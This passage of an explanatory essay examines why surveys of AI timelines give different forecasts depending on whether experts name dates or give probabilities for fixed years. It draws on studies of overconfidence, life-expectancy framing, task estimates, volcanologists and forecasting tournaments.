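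They tested this in ten studies, with the analysis planned in advance. Participants made a best guess, for example about how many points a football team would score. Some also assigned probabilities to the whole range of possible scores. Everyone then answered the same questions about their confidence, such as how likely their guess was to be within five points of the result. If filling in a distribution reduces overconfidence, people who did so should have been less confident in their guesses.

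Hu and Simmons expected that filling in a distribution would lower people's stated likelihood that their guesses were close, but the likelihood usually rose. In a study of 583 football fans, it was 4.3 percentage points higher than in a group given no extra task. In two basketball studies, it was 5.4 and 5.2 points higher. One study, about preferences such as pizza or pasta, found no effect. The increases were small, but the participants were already overconfident. The football fans' guesses were within five points 38% of the time, while their average stated likelihood was 61%.

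In most of Hu and Simmons's studies, the intervals computed from the distributions were still wider than those people produced directly, as Haran and colleagues had found. The basketball studies suggest how a distribution can give wider intervals and still make people more confident. Some participants first marked every range of scores they thought possible and then assigned probabilities. More than 60% of them gave some probability to a range they had just left unmarked. Yet people put most of their probability close to their best guess, and Hu and Simmons think that seeing it there reassured them. Marking the possible ranges without assigning probabilities barely changed confidence.

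The two papers also report different results on whether working with categories has a lasting effect. In the presidents experiment, people who worked with categories first went on to give direct intervals about 21 years wide, compared with 16 years for people who started with direct intervals. Hu and Simmons ran a cleaner test and could not reproduce this effect.

A forecaster who wants 90% intervals that contain the truth about 90% of the time can use the categories even if people fill some of them out of politeness. This is a bigger problem for a researcher who wants to know what experts believe, because the extra width may not be part of their beliefs. A survey that asked AI researchers for a probability for every decade would probably get wider curves than ESPAI does, but the wider curves alone wouldn't show that the researchers had become more cautious.

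The football results show that people can still be overconfident in interval evaluation. The question "How likely is your guess to be within five points?" fixes the values and asks for a probability, yet the fans overestimated that probability by 23 percentage points. One difference is that the fans judged a range around their own guess, while the students who rated population intervals judged someone else's numbers. A fixed-years survey is closer to the students' task because the researchers choose the years. Still, an expert whose best guess happens to be 20 years may judge "within 20 years" much as the fans judged their own predictions.

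### An experiment in which giving values worked better

Eyting and Schmidt (2019), in *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*, found the reverse of the usual format effect. They assigned 282 participants in a Frankfurt laboratory either to give probabilities for four fixed intervals or to give three values, for the 25%, 50% and 75% points of a CDF. The tasks included the sum of ten dice, the number of dots on a screen and the temperature in Frankfurt on a past day. Participants answered once, received a weak or a strong hint, and answered again.

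Eyting and Schmidt fitted a cumulative distribution function (CDF) to each person's answers and checked where the true value fell on it. If the curves are well calibrated, the true values should be spread evenly from the bottom of the curve to the top. If too many fall near the two ends, the curves are too narrow. They tested calibration on five tasks, each before a hint, after a weak hint and after a strong one, which made fifteen comparisons. The group that gave probabilities was overconfident in eight of them, and the group that gave values was overconfident in none.

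Unlike ESPAI's fixed-probabilities question, the second group's instructions never mentioned a probability. Participants gave one answer for a case where guessing too high was penalized three times as heavily as guessing too low, a second for equal penalties, and a third for the reverse of the first case. In the first case, the best answer is the one with a 25% chance of being too high. People make this kind of adjustment when they leave early for a train. The experiment also covered only the middle half of each distribution, while the experiments with 90% intervals required people to judge rare outcomes. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that experts can say by what year HLMI is 90% likely.

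People who gave values also centred their forecasts wrongly for the dots and the temperature, while people who gave probabilities did not. Eyting and Schmidt suspect that the interval boundaries served as hints. Participants who knew little were more accurate with the boundaries, and participants who had received a strong hint generally did better without them.

The 10, 20 and 50 years in a fixed-years question could serve as hints in the same way, because a respondent with no view of her own may conclude that experts consider this the relevant period. In Frankfurt the hint was good because the boundaries divided the attainable values into four equal parts, but nobody knows whether the next fifty years is the right period to suggest for HLMI.

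Ease of use doesn't clearly favour one direction either. The Frankfurt participants were faster when they gave values, but participants in the probability wheel comparison were slightly faster when they gave probabilities for fixed values. The exact wording probably affects speed more than the direction does.

### First guesses and round numbers

Anchoring is another common explanation for narrow intervals. A person starts from a number that comes to mind and moves away from it, but not far enough. If that number is her best guess, her answers to fixed-probabilities questions should fall too close to it. For example, someone who first thinks "20 years" might write 10 and 35 for her 10% and 90% dates when her knowledge would justify 5 and 50.

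For fixed-years questions, what anchoring predicts depends on where the expert starts. If she starts from her best guess of 20 years, any year well beyond it will seem safe, so she may give 90% for year 35, and her curve would again be too steep. If she starts from even odds and adjusts for the particular year, her probabilities will stay too close to 50% and her curve will be too flat. Anchoring can therefore account for almost any fixed-years result after the fact, which makes it a less useful explanation.

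In one of their studies, with 1,816 participants, Hu and Simmons varied whether people gave their best guess before or after filling in a distribution. Confidence rose by about the same amount either way. This suggests that writing down a guess first is not the main cause of the rise, though people may well form a guess in their heads before they write anything.

Rounding can also change the width of a forecast. Someone who believes the probabilities of four categories are 4%, 46%, 46% and 4% may write 0%, 50%, 50% and 0%. Each number changes by only four points, but the distribution loses both tails. Eyting and Schmidt list such rounding as a possible reason why the group that gave probabilities was overconfident. In a timeline survey, an expert who rounds a 4% chance within the next ten years down to 0% appears to rule out an event she only considers unlikely.

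An answer of 50% can have the opposite effect. Some people write it to mean "I have no idea", and they might do so whether the form asks about year 20 or year 40. Such answers raise low probabilities and lower high ones, which makes the curve too flat. A survey could detect them by asking different people about different years. The share of people who write exactly 50% should peak near the year that the group considers an even bet if the answers reflect real judgements, but stay much the same from year to year if they mean "no idea".

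People who answer a fixed-probabilities question can't use 50% in this way, because the probability is already on the form. They have to express their ignorance as a number of years, and they probably choose a round one such as 20, 50 or 100, which could make the date earlier or later. The answer also looks more informative than it is, because "50 years" from someone with no idea looks the same as "50 years" from someone who has thought about it for a decade.

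### From temperatures to one-off events

*Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* cites studies that found overprecision in forecasts of real-life quantities as well as in general knowledge. Haran and colleagues cite work that found the same problem in expert judgements, including those of climate scientists. *Overconfidence and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Intervals*, a later thesis on the model that Hansson and colleagues used, found that working memory limits how many examples a person can use at once, so experience alone doesn't prevent overprecision. Hansson and colleagues had thought that experts should do better because they know more examples. Given these findings, many AI researchers probably put their 10% and 90% dates too close together.

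It is harder to say whether fixed-years questions would correct this. Someone estimating the population of Burma can recall other countries, but an expert forecasting HLMI has no earlier arrivals to recall, so she has to imagine scenarios or borrow from the history of other technologies. Her scenarios may all depend on one assumption, for example that progress continues at its recent pace. If that assumption is wrong, the true date may lie outside all of them, and her fixed-years probabilities will be wrong too. Under the small-sample model, probabilities are accurate on average only if people's examples are a fair sample of what could happen.

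The laboratory quantities also had familiar limits. People know roughly how hot Pittsburgh can get, and the form for the presidents allowed only years from 1900 to 1999. HLMI, by contrast, could arrive in 5 years, in 500 years or never. A form with categories would need a last box for "after 2100 or never", and these experiments provide little evidence about how people would fill it, because the true value never fell in an open-ended category.

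The psychologist Jon Baron doubts that an analyst could skip these questions and instead stretch every expert's interval by a standard amount. In a reply quoted in the blog post *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), he writes that no mathematical correction will work consistently, though "some psychological manipulations might help a lot". The three experiments by Haran and colleagues support his doubt about mathematical corrections. When participants gave 90% intervals directly, the intervals contained the true answer 74%, 54% and 29% of the time. If the errors follow a normal curve around the midpoints, reaching 90% would require multiplying the widths by about 1.5, 2.2 and 4.4. The right multiplier varied threefold among three fairly simple tasks, and no experiment has measured it for events decades away.

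## Experiments on dates, durations and lifespans

Narrow intervals alone can't explain why people who give probabilities put HLMI about twice as far away as people who name dates. Other experiments are more relevant because the unknown in them is a time: the age at which someone will die, the hours a job will take or the days until an event. Questions about death are especially useful because everyone knows it will come and life tables show roughly when.

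### Living to 85 or dying by 85

In *Life Expectancy as a Constructed Belief*, Payne, Sagara and colleagues (2013) surveyed about 2,300 people in three studies on their chances of survival. Some gave the chance that they would live to a certain age or older (the live-to version), and others gave the chance that they would die at that age or younger (the die-by version). The two chances should add up to a few points more than 100%, because both versions count people who die at exactly that age.

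The Alliance for Lifetime Income's *New Takes on the Annuity Puzzle* (2022) gives the average answers for age 85:

| Study | Alive at 85 (live-to) | Dead by 85 (die-by) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 68% | 123% |
| 2 | 52% | 70% | 122% |
| 3 | 57% | 67% | 124% |

Whichever outcome the question named, people gave it more than half the probability.

To turn these chances into a life expectancy, Payne and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers. Comerford and Robinson (2017), who reused the method in *Die-by framing both lengthens and shortens life*, explain that it adds two points to the stated chances: a 100% chance of being alive at the respondent's current age and a 0% chance at age 130. A regression through all the points gives a Weibull curve, which, like the gamma, has two parameters. The age at which the curve reaches a 50% chance of death counts as the person's life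 expectancy. By this measure, people in the live-to groups expected to live 7.4 to 9.2 years longer than those in the die-by groups.

In the third study, participants also listed their thoughts about reaching or not reaching 85, and later marked each one as being about living, dying or neither, and as positive, negative or neutral. According to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Life Expectancy Predictions*, the live-to group had more thoughts about living and fewer about dying. People with more positive thoughts about being alive at 85 also gave themselves a higher chance of it. The wording may therefore affect which reasons people look for first. But someone who already expects a long life will also list positive thoughts, so the correlation between people's thoughts and their estimates is weaker evidence than the difference between the two groups, which the experimenters created by varying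 the wording.

The live-to answers were closer to US government life tables for ages below 80, and the die-by answers were closer for ages above 80. Relative to the tables, people in both groups underestimated their chances of reaching ages below 80 and overestimated their chances of reaching ages above 80.

Both groups answered the equivalent of a fixed-years question, so these studies don't compare the two directions. ESPAI's "how likely within 20 years?" resembles the die-by version because it asks for the chance that an event will have happened.

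### Asking for an age instead of a chance

Comerford and Robinson added questions that ask for an age instead of a probability. They assigned UK residents to one of four questions and analysed 417 sets of answers. One group gave their chances of living to 65, 75, 85 and 95, and another gave their chances of dying by those ages. The other two groups each completed one sentence, either "I expect to live to age ___" or "I expect to die by age ___".

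Among people who gave chances, the die-by wording lowered estimated life expectancy by six or seven years, much as it had for Payne and colleagues. Among people who named an age, it raised the estimate by three years. A second survey confirmed this reversal in a representative British sample of 1,086 people who named an age. The average was 83.5 years with the die-by wording and 81.7 with the live-to wording.

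Comerford and Robinson had expected the effect to be smaller for stated ages, but it reversed, and they say they can't explain why. One possible reason is the word "by". Someone who thinks she will probably die at 84 can truthfully say that she expects to die by 90, and also that she expects to live to 80.

They found clearer evidence about the chances. Suppose someone always reports a probability five points above what she believes. If she believes she has a 15% chance of reaching some age, she reports 20% in the live-to version. In the die-by version, she reports a 90% chance of dying instead of 85%, which implies only a 10% chance of survival. Rounding produced a similar imbalance in real answers. Of the 21 people who treated survival to 65 as certain, 18 had written a 100% chance of living and only three a 0% chance of dying.

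Teppa, Thorp and Bateman (2015), in *Family, friends and framing*, used larger samples of about 2,100 Dutch and 2,200 Australian adults. Respondents rated their chance of survival at six ages on a scale from 0 to 10, then named the age they thought they were equally likely to die before or after. The wording had a large effect on the ratings at all six ages, but it made no significant difference to the 50% age in the Netherlands (78.3 and 78.1 years) and changed it by only about two years in Australia (74.1 and 72.2).

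Rappange, van Exel and Brouwer (2016), in *A short note on measuring subjective life expectancy*, also asked the same people both kinds of question. When asked to name an age, their 737 Dutch respondents expected to live to 80.2 on average. The chances they gave of living to 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 implied a 50% chance of living to 83.6.

The next table shows how much later people predict they will die when they give chances for set ages than when they name an age. The rows for the Dutch and Australian samples of Teppa and colleagues are approximate because the first figure is the age at which the average chance of survival falls to 50%.

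| Respondents | Live-to wording | Die-by wording |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch (Rappange and colleagues) | 3 years later | not asked |
| Dutch (Teppa and colleagues) | 7 years later | 2 years later |
| Australian (Teppa and colleagues) | 15 years later | 4 years later |
| British (Comerford and Robinson) | 0 to 1 year later | 9 years earlier |

In the live-to column, fixed ages give the later forecast, as fixed years do in the AI surveys. The die-by column is closer to the HLMI question, but there the British result contradicts the other two. The questions were worded differently, which might matter. British respondents completed "I expect to die by age ___", whereas Dutch and Australian respondents named an age with even odds of dying before or after it. The Dutch and Australian wording is closer to ESPAI's request for a 50% year, which slightly favours the pattern of later forecasts under fixed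 ages.

### How long for the work, or how much work in the time

*To Read Two Pages, I Need 5 Minutes* (Halkjelsvik, Jørgensen and Teigen, 2011) compared asking people how long a task will take with asking how much of it they can finish in a given time. Earlier research had shown that people underestimate the time for large tasks and often overestimate it for small ones, so they seem to expect to work faster on large tasks. When Halkjelsvik and colleagues fixed the time and asked for the amount of work, the pattern reversed, and people expected to work faster in short periods.

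Students who had five minutes expected to read four pages, while students who had 30 minutes expected to read ten, only two and a half times as many pages in six times as much time. Software professionals expected to finish about 20% of a project in 20 hours and 50% in 100 hours, so they expected to work half as fast over a period five times as long.

Both patterns have the same explanation. According to the British Psychological Society's summary of the research, people judge small magnitudes as disproportionately larger than big ones. Their answers therefore grow too slowly as the magnitude increases, whether they are estimating minutes or pages.

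If the same applies to AI forecasts, someone asked how long HLMI will take would give too early a date, because the task is very large. Someone asked what will happen within 40 years would expect too little progress, because the period is long. Fixed years should therefore give later forecasts than fixed probabilities for distant events. For short periods, people should expect too much progress, so fixed years should give earlier forecasts than fixed probabilities.

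The answers about subjective experience that Dreksler and colleagues collected have this shape: people gave higher chances for 2034 and lower ones for 2100 when asked about fixed years. The HLMI answers don't, since asking about fixed years produced lower chances even at ten years. The comparison is also loose, because a reader controls how fast she reads and can remember earlier books, while an AI researcher is judging the chance that the whole field will reach a milestone nobody has reached.

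### Counting from today

People may also give early dates because they start from the present. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2009), in *Anchoring on the "Here" and "Now" in Time and Distance Judgments*, asked some people "How many days until...?" and others "On what date...?" The two questions are equivalent, but when the interval was uncertain, people asked for days consistently gave shorter intervals than people asked for a date. LeBoeuf and Shafir suggest that people asked for days count forward from today and stop too soon, while people asked for a date can go straight to a part of the calendar.

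LeBoeuf and Shafir's earlier paper, *The long and short of it*, shows that people also adjust too little from a starting value when they judge physical quantities. Participants tried to recreate a length, weight or loudness they had just experienced. Those who increased a small starting value settled on lower values than those who decreased a large one. Participants given no starting value also settled on low values, perhaps because they chose a very small starting value themselves.

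ESPAI's fixed-probabilities form has blanks for a number of years, so it should produce early answers if counting forward from today causes the gap. Dreksler and colleagues collected calendar years instead and found no significant difference between the two directions at the 50% point, which fits that explanation. But their survey was about a different event, so the answer format may not be the reason. Counting also can't fully explain the gap for lifespans, because Rappange and colleagues' respondents named an age rather than a number of remaining years and still gave earlier answers than their stated chances of survival implied.

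The wording of the fixed-years question may matter in a similar way. *Temporal Frames of Life Expectancy* (Faro, Tetik and colleagues, 2025) shows that a remaining lifetime feels shorter to people when it is described as "34 more years" than as "until the age of 84". If "within 40 years" feels shorter than "by 2063", respondents may give it a lower probability. But someone to whom 20 years feels short may also write a larger number when asked for a date, which would work against the effect that LeBoeuf and Shafir found.

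### Why fixed years might give later AI forecasts

The years printed on the form may suggest a normal range for HLMI, as the interval boundaries may have served as hints in the Frankfurt experiment. Rappange and colleagues found a possible case of this. Their respondents in their fifties first gave their chance of reaching 60, and those in their sixties first gave their chance of reaching 70. The chances the younger group gave were almost the same as those the older group gave for ages ten years later. This could be an effect of the first age on the list, though people who have already survived to 65 have good reason to expect a later death. Payne and colleagues varied the first age among 55, 65 and 75 and found no effect.

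A suggested range would also push the AI forecasts in the opposite direction from the observed difference. Spreading probability evenly over the periods on the HLMI form gives 25%, 50% and 75% at 10, 20 and 40 years. The median dates from 2023, joined by straight lines, already imply 23%, 50% and 77%, so the range would barely change the answers of an expert with that view. Yet people who were given those years answered with median probabilities of 10%, 30% and 50%. For full automation of labor, the form lists 10, 20 and 50 years, while people who named dates put the 50% point 70 years away. A range that stops at 50 years should make that milestone seem closer, but the people who saw it gave the later forecast.

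An experiment could still settle this by asking one group about 5, 10 and 20 years and another about 20, 50 and 100. If respondents take the listed years as a hint about the plausible range, the first group should give a higher chance for year 20, because it is the last date on their list and the first on the other group's. The gap between these answers and those of a group asked to name dates would then depend on which years were listed. If both groups give the same chance for year 20, the suggested range does not cause the gap.

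Asking for a 10% year may also imply that the event will happen. An expert who doubts that HLMI will ever arrive might answer as if it were certain to. The lifespan studies can't support this explanation, since nobody doubts that people die, but they show that large gaps can arise without such doubt. The best evidence for it is a warning from Dreksler and colleagues that the lack of a "never" option on their form may have made the dates too early.

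Doubt that HLMI will ever arrive has too little effect on early dates to explain the HLMI gap. If an expert's dates follow the gamma curve fitted to the median dates, including a 20% chance that HLMI never arrives moves her 10% date from about 5 years to 6 and her 50% date from 20 to 26. To move her 10% date to 10 years, where the fixed-years group puts it, she would need to see a nearly 60% chance of "never". Her probability of HLMI by year 40 would then be only about 34%, below the 50% that the fixed-years group gave. Adding a "never" box, or first asking whether HLMI will ever arrive, would test this explanation directly. If the gap at the 10% point stayed the same size, the presupposition that HLMI will arrive could account for only a small part of it.

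Asking "How likely by 2043?" might instead make people think of reasons for delay. They may go through everything that must happen first, such as better hardware, new methods and cheap enough robots, and think of how each step could stall. Payne and colleagues provide evidence that wording changes which reasons come to mind, but in their studies, naming an event made it seem more likely. People asked about dying by 85 gave death a 68% chance, while the answers of those asked about living to 85 implied only a 45% chance of death. By that logic, asking about HLMI arriving by 2043 should make people think of reasons it would arrive, and so give earlier forecasts.

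The effect could differ for a technology that has never existed, because people know many ways to die but no completed route to HLMI. Nobody in these studies listed thoughts about AI, so a new survey would have to ask for them. If people given fixed years listed no more obstacles than people who named dates, the explanation would be wrong. A second test would ask some respondents for the chance that HLMI will *not* have arrived within 20 years. If a deadline makes people think of delays whichever outcome the question names, both wordings should imply about the same low chance of arrival. If the wording that names arrival gives a clearly higher chance, AI forecasts follow the pattern of the lifespan studies, and some other cause must outweigh that effect.

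Finally, people may adjust too little from a low starting point. When asked for dates, they would start from today and name dates that are too early. When asked for probabilities, they would start from 0% and give numbers that are too low, which makes the event look too far away. Together, these errors would produce a gap in the observed direction.

Suppose every median answer about HLMI in 2023 fell a fifth short of where it should have been. Dividing the answers by 0.8 gives corrected dates of about 6, 25 and 63 years, and corrected probabilities of 12.5%, 37.5% and 62.5%. With straight lines between the dates, the two sets then nearly agree:

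| HLMI, 2023 | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by dates, as given | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| Probabilities, as given | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Implied by dates, corrected | 18% | 39% | 66% |
| Probabilities, corrected | 13% | 38% | 63% |

The same correction works for the one point the two versions share for full automation of labor. It moves the 10% date from 40 years to 50, and raises the chance within 50 years from 10% to 12.5%. It fails for retail sales, where it would raise the median chance by 2073 from 90% to 112.5%. A shortfall that shrinks as the probability approaches 100% would avoid this, but the extra freedom would also make it easier to fit to any data.

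The studies of lifespans also count against the half of the explanation about probabilities. If people started from 0% and stopped too low, their chances of living to 85 and of dying by then would add up to less than 100%. In all three studies by Payne and colleagues, the two added up to more than 120%. The counting experiments of LeBoeuf and Shafir give better support to the half about dates, as does the tendency to underestimate large tasks that Halkjelsvik and colleagues describe. If that half were the whole explanation, people naming dates for HLMI would have to stop about halfway, and people naming the 10% date for full automation would have to stop about four fifths of the way.

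Changing the form of the answer would be an easy way to test this. One group could give the number of years until HLMI is 50% likely, another could give the calendar year, and a third could give probabilities for calendar years. If people count forward from the present and stop too soon, the second group should give later dates than the first and come closer to the third. If the first two groups gave the same dates and the gap to the third stayed at a factor of two, counting from today could not be the main cause of the gap. The explanation for the probabilities needs a different test, in which some respondents first see a distant year by which they consider HLMI almost certain and then work back towards the present. If a low starting point is what keeps probabilities down, these respondents should give higher probabilities for the earlier years.

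## People who answered in both directions

Building a merged distribution for one person requires her answers to both versions of the question, but ESPAI and the survey on subjective experience gave each researcher only one. Participants in some of the lifespan studies answered both, as did volcanologists in one survey and a small group of practised forecasters. A large tournament nearly did the same, but its two questions were about similar rather than identical events.

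### Volcanologists on their own volcanoes

Donovan, Eiser and Sparks (2017), in *Expert opinion and probabilistic volcanic risk assessment*, report a 2011 survey of scientists at volcano observatories, the agencies that monitor volcanoes and advise governments. Each scientist named the volcano she worked on and answered questions about its next major eruption. She rated the likelihood of an eruption in the next 3, 30 and 300 years from 1 to 7, then wrote each likelihood as "1 chance in" some number. She also filled in the number of years within which the volcano would "certainly" erupt, and the number within which an eruption had at least a 50:50 chance.

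Of the 70 respondents, 50 (71%) contradicted themselves somewhere. Some of the contradictions were unrelated to the direction of the question. Ten scientists gave a higher chance of an eruption within 3 years than within 30. About half of these contradictions also appeared in the 1-to-7 ratings, so the "1 in N" notation probably didn't cause them. Donovan and colleagues suggest that these scientists took the 30-year question to exclude the eruption they expected within three years. Eighteen of those who named dates put the 50:50 date later than the date by which they were certain.

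The conflicts between the two directions were more common, and most of them went the same way:

| Chances compared with | Chances too low for the date | Chances too high for the date |
|---|---|---|
| The 50:50 date | 32 scientists | 5 scientists |
| The "certain" date | 31 scientists | 7 scientists |

Like the AI researchers in ESPAI, the volcanologists gave later forecasts when they were given fixed years and asked for probabilities, but here the same people answered in both directions.

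The conflicts with the "certain" date are weaker evidence than those with the 50:50 date. To be consistent, anyone who gave a "certain" date less than 300 years away had to write "1 in 1" for 300 years, but people often say "certainly" when they mean 95%. There is also no whole-number answer between 1 in 1 and 1 in 2, so a scientist who believed the probability was 80% had no natural way to write it. Neither problem affects the 50:50 date. Some of the imbalance in the 50:50 conflicts may be a ceiling effect, because many of these volcanoes were very likely to erupt within 300 years, and a careless answer about a near-certain event can only be too low.

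Donovan and colleagues think scientists may have been reluctant to write "1 in 1" but comfortable naming a period that was long enough. They also suggest that a period chosen by someone else is harder to judge. Nine scientists named dates but gave no chances, which fits the second suggestion.

Some answers conflicted too much for any method of merging them to be useful. In one example from the paper, a scientist gives a 10% chance of an eruption within 300 years but a 50% chance within 20. If the yearly chance is constant, a 50% chance within 20 years implies a 99.997% chance within 300. Averaging that with 10% gives 55%, which matches neither answer, and fitting a single curve to both would be just as arbitrary. The scientist probably misread one of the questions, and the only remedy is to ask her again.

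### Two similar questions in one tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. Eighty of them were superforecasters, people who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments, and the rest were experts on AI or other risks. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar reports their answers to two questions about advanced AI.

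In one question, respondents estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would have affirmed by 2030, 2050 and 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. In the other, they gave the years by which they saw a 5%, 50% and 95% chance that a single "advanced AI" system would have passed four tests. The system had to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to expose it, answer questions across many fields of expertise, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from about 100 hours of play.

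To compare the directions, we can draw straight lines between the median chances and see where they cross 50%:

| Median answers | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| By 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| By 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Year of 50% implied by these chances | 2077 | 2056 | 2055 |
| Year of 50% named for advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |

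The fixed-years question again gives the later forecast, by 17 years for superforecasters and about ten years for experts. Counted from 2022, the wait is a little over 40% longer for both groups, much less than the doubling for HLMI in the 2023 ESPAI.

The two events differ, however, and this could explain the whole gap. A system might pass all four tests without Bostrom calling it AGI. Hadshar takes the answers as a sign that superforecasters thought advanced AI would be easier to reach. If they did, the direction of the question accounts for less than the observed 40%, and perhaps for none of it. But a forecaster who thought Bostrom would use the term freely, before any one system could pass all four tests, would have reason to put his announcement earlier. For that forecaster, the effect of the direction would have to be larger than the gap suggests.

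The medians also come from partly different people. Depending on the year, 12 to 15 experts answered the Bostrom question, and only five of them were experts on AI. Dates for advanced AI came from 23 or 24 experts, of whom only nine were experts on AI.

In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a median 13% chance that by 2070 there would be AI that could cheaply replace human labour entirely, or that would transform the world as profoundly. Straight lines through the superforecasters' tournament answers to the Bostrom question give 42% for the same year, and lines through their dates for advanced AI give 57%. All three figures are labelled some version of "AGI" or "advanced AI", but the strictest definition lowers the forecast far more than the change of direction does. The later survey also had more superforecasters, 78 compared with about 30 for each tournament question.

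The same survey contains a contradiction that involves neither a new direction nor a new event. It asked for the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as a year in which the world economy grows to more than 115% of its previous peak. It also asked whether growth of that size would happen by 2100, without using the label:

| Median chance | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
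| "Transformative AI" by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |
| The same growth by 2100 | 3% | 10% | 5% |

The median chance was lower for 2100 than for 2070, so at least some people must have given the later date a lower chance. The label may have led them to think about AI in one question and about economic history in the other. An analyst who finds a conflict between answers in the two directions should remember that these forecasters, after four months of practice, also gave conflicting answers to two fixed-years questions.

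### Eight forecasters, six answers each

Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records in forecasting contests, provides the cleanest comparison (Samotsvety, 2023). In January 2023, eight members each gave the chance of AGI by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and the years by which it would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Both sets of answers concern the same event, a system that could pass a Turing test with hostile judges against a person who is in the top 5% for general knowledge and can consult experts.

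None of the eight contradicted themselves, since the probabilities never fall when each person's answers are sorted by date. One member, listed as F3, gave 10% by 2027, 28% by 2030, 50% by 2039, 70% by 2050, 87% by 2100 and 90% by 2120. F3's merged distribution is a curve through all six points, with no conflicting answers to reconcile.

That test is easy to pass, because answers about different years constrain each other only loosely. A harder one is to work out each person's 50% date from the stated chances alone, using straight lines again, and compare it with the date that person named:

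| Forecaster | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | 50% date from the chances | 50% date named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39% | 75% | 2036 | 2034 |
| F3 | 28% | 70% | 2040 | 2039 |
| F4 | 26% | 58% | 2045 | 2039 |
| F5 | 35% | 73% | 2038 | 2037 |
| F6 | 40% | 65% | 2038 | 2035 |
| F7 | 33% | 65% | 2041 | 2037 |
| F8 | 20% | 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| F9 | 23% | 44% | 2063 | 2060 |

The 50% dates interpolated from people's probabilities are never earlier than the dates they gave directly, and are two and a half years later on average, far less than the 17-year gap in ESPAI. Even this small difference may come from interpolating with straight lines. All eight forecasts rise quickly at first and then slow down, and a curve of that shape reaches 50% sooner than a straight line between the same two points.

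These people regularly make probability forecasts, which may explain why their two sets of answers agree. They may also have adjusted one set to fit the other. For example, F8 gave a 50% chance by 2050 and also named 2050 as the 50% year. F8 may have a settled view, or may have copied one answer from the other.

F1 and F6 named no year for 90%. Both thought that a catastrophe might prevent AGI from ever arriving, and put the chance that it would arrive at all between 80% and 90%. The fixed-years question let them express this view, and they answered 78% and 80% by 2100. The group's average year for 90%, 2164, excludes them both.

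The research organisation Epoch AI later fitted a curve to each member's forecast and combined the curves with the geometric mean of odds. Its usual method fits gamma curves, which must eventually reach 100%. The combined forecast gave an 89% chance of AGI by 2100, while Samotsvety had obtained 82% by applying the same kind of average directly to the members' stated chances. It also reached 10% in 2024, earlier than any of the eight members had forecast. With six coherent answers per person, an analyst could have avoided both distortions by connecting each person's points instead of fitting a curve.

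### First whether, then when

A survey can also use each direction for a different part of the forecast. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026, it asked how likely it was that more than half of the panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It then asked what year this would happen, assuming it did. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all the useful non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

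According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' median probability for the event was 80%. Assuming it happens, their median years by which the chance reaches 25%, 50% and 75% were 2039, 2050 and 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a middle year of 2047.

For one expert, the two answers combine by multiplication. Let q be her chance that the panel agrees before 2100, and G(t) her chance that it has agreed by year t if it does so before 2100. Then, for any t before 2100,

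$$F(t) = q\,G(t)$$

An expert whose own answers happened to equal all the medians would have this distribution:

| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

Her overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, halfway between 2050 and 2065, because that requires a conditional chance of 62.5%. A headline that gives 2050 as her forecast leaves out the condition and makes her date seven years too early. Her remaining 20% includes agreement in 2110 or 2150 as well as "never", although her curve resembles one that levels off to allow for "never".

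The panel's published medians can't be multiplied in this way, because they may belong to different people. Three invented experts illustrate the problem:

| Expert | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if so | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| B | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| C | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 15% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median of the experts' own forecasts is 15%. If B and C swapped their answers about 2050, B's overall chance would be 40% and C's 3%, and the median would be 40%. Multiplying the medians works when the experts who are most confident that AGI will come also expect it soonest. That may be roughly true of the panel, but confirming it requires each expert's pair of answers.

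The median year also gives too much weight to experts who think agreement is unlikely. An expert who sees a 5% chance of agreement before 2100 still names a year in case it happens, and her year counts as much as anyone else's. Multiplying each expert's answers before averaging the overall chances solves this, because her dates then receive only 5% of the probability in her forecast.

The two-step format gives sceptics a sensible way to answer, which ESPAI's fixed-probabilities form does not. But it can't reveal a framing effect, because an answer about whether AGI will come before 2100 can't contradict an answer about when it will come if it does. An expert who would give very different forecasts in the two directions therefore looks consistent. To detect the effect, the panel would need a third question that overlaps with the others, such as the overall chance by 2050. An expert with the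 median answers would say 40% if consistent.

### What the first answer does to the second

When one person answers several questions about the same event, her first answer can influence the others. The volcano survey shows this within a single direction. Almost four fifths of the scientists got their answer for each later period by multiplying the previous one by a whole number, often ten. This is reasonable for small chances. If the yearly chance is constant, a 1 in 100 chance within 3 years means a 9.6% chance within 30 years, which is almost ten times as much. But multiplying by ten again gives 100% within 300 years, and the correct figure is 63%. Multiplying also repeats any mistake in the first answer, so a scientist who writes 1 in 50 for the first period when she means 1 in 100 doubles her chance for 30 years as well.

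Nineteen scientists doubled the number of years to their 50:50 date to get the date by which they were certain. If the yearly chance is constant, the probability by that later date is only 75%, so this shortcut makes the forecast much too narrow.

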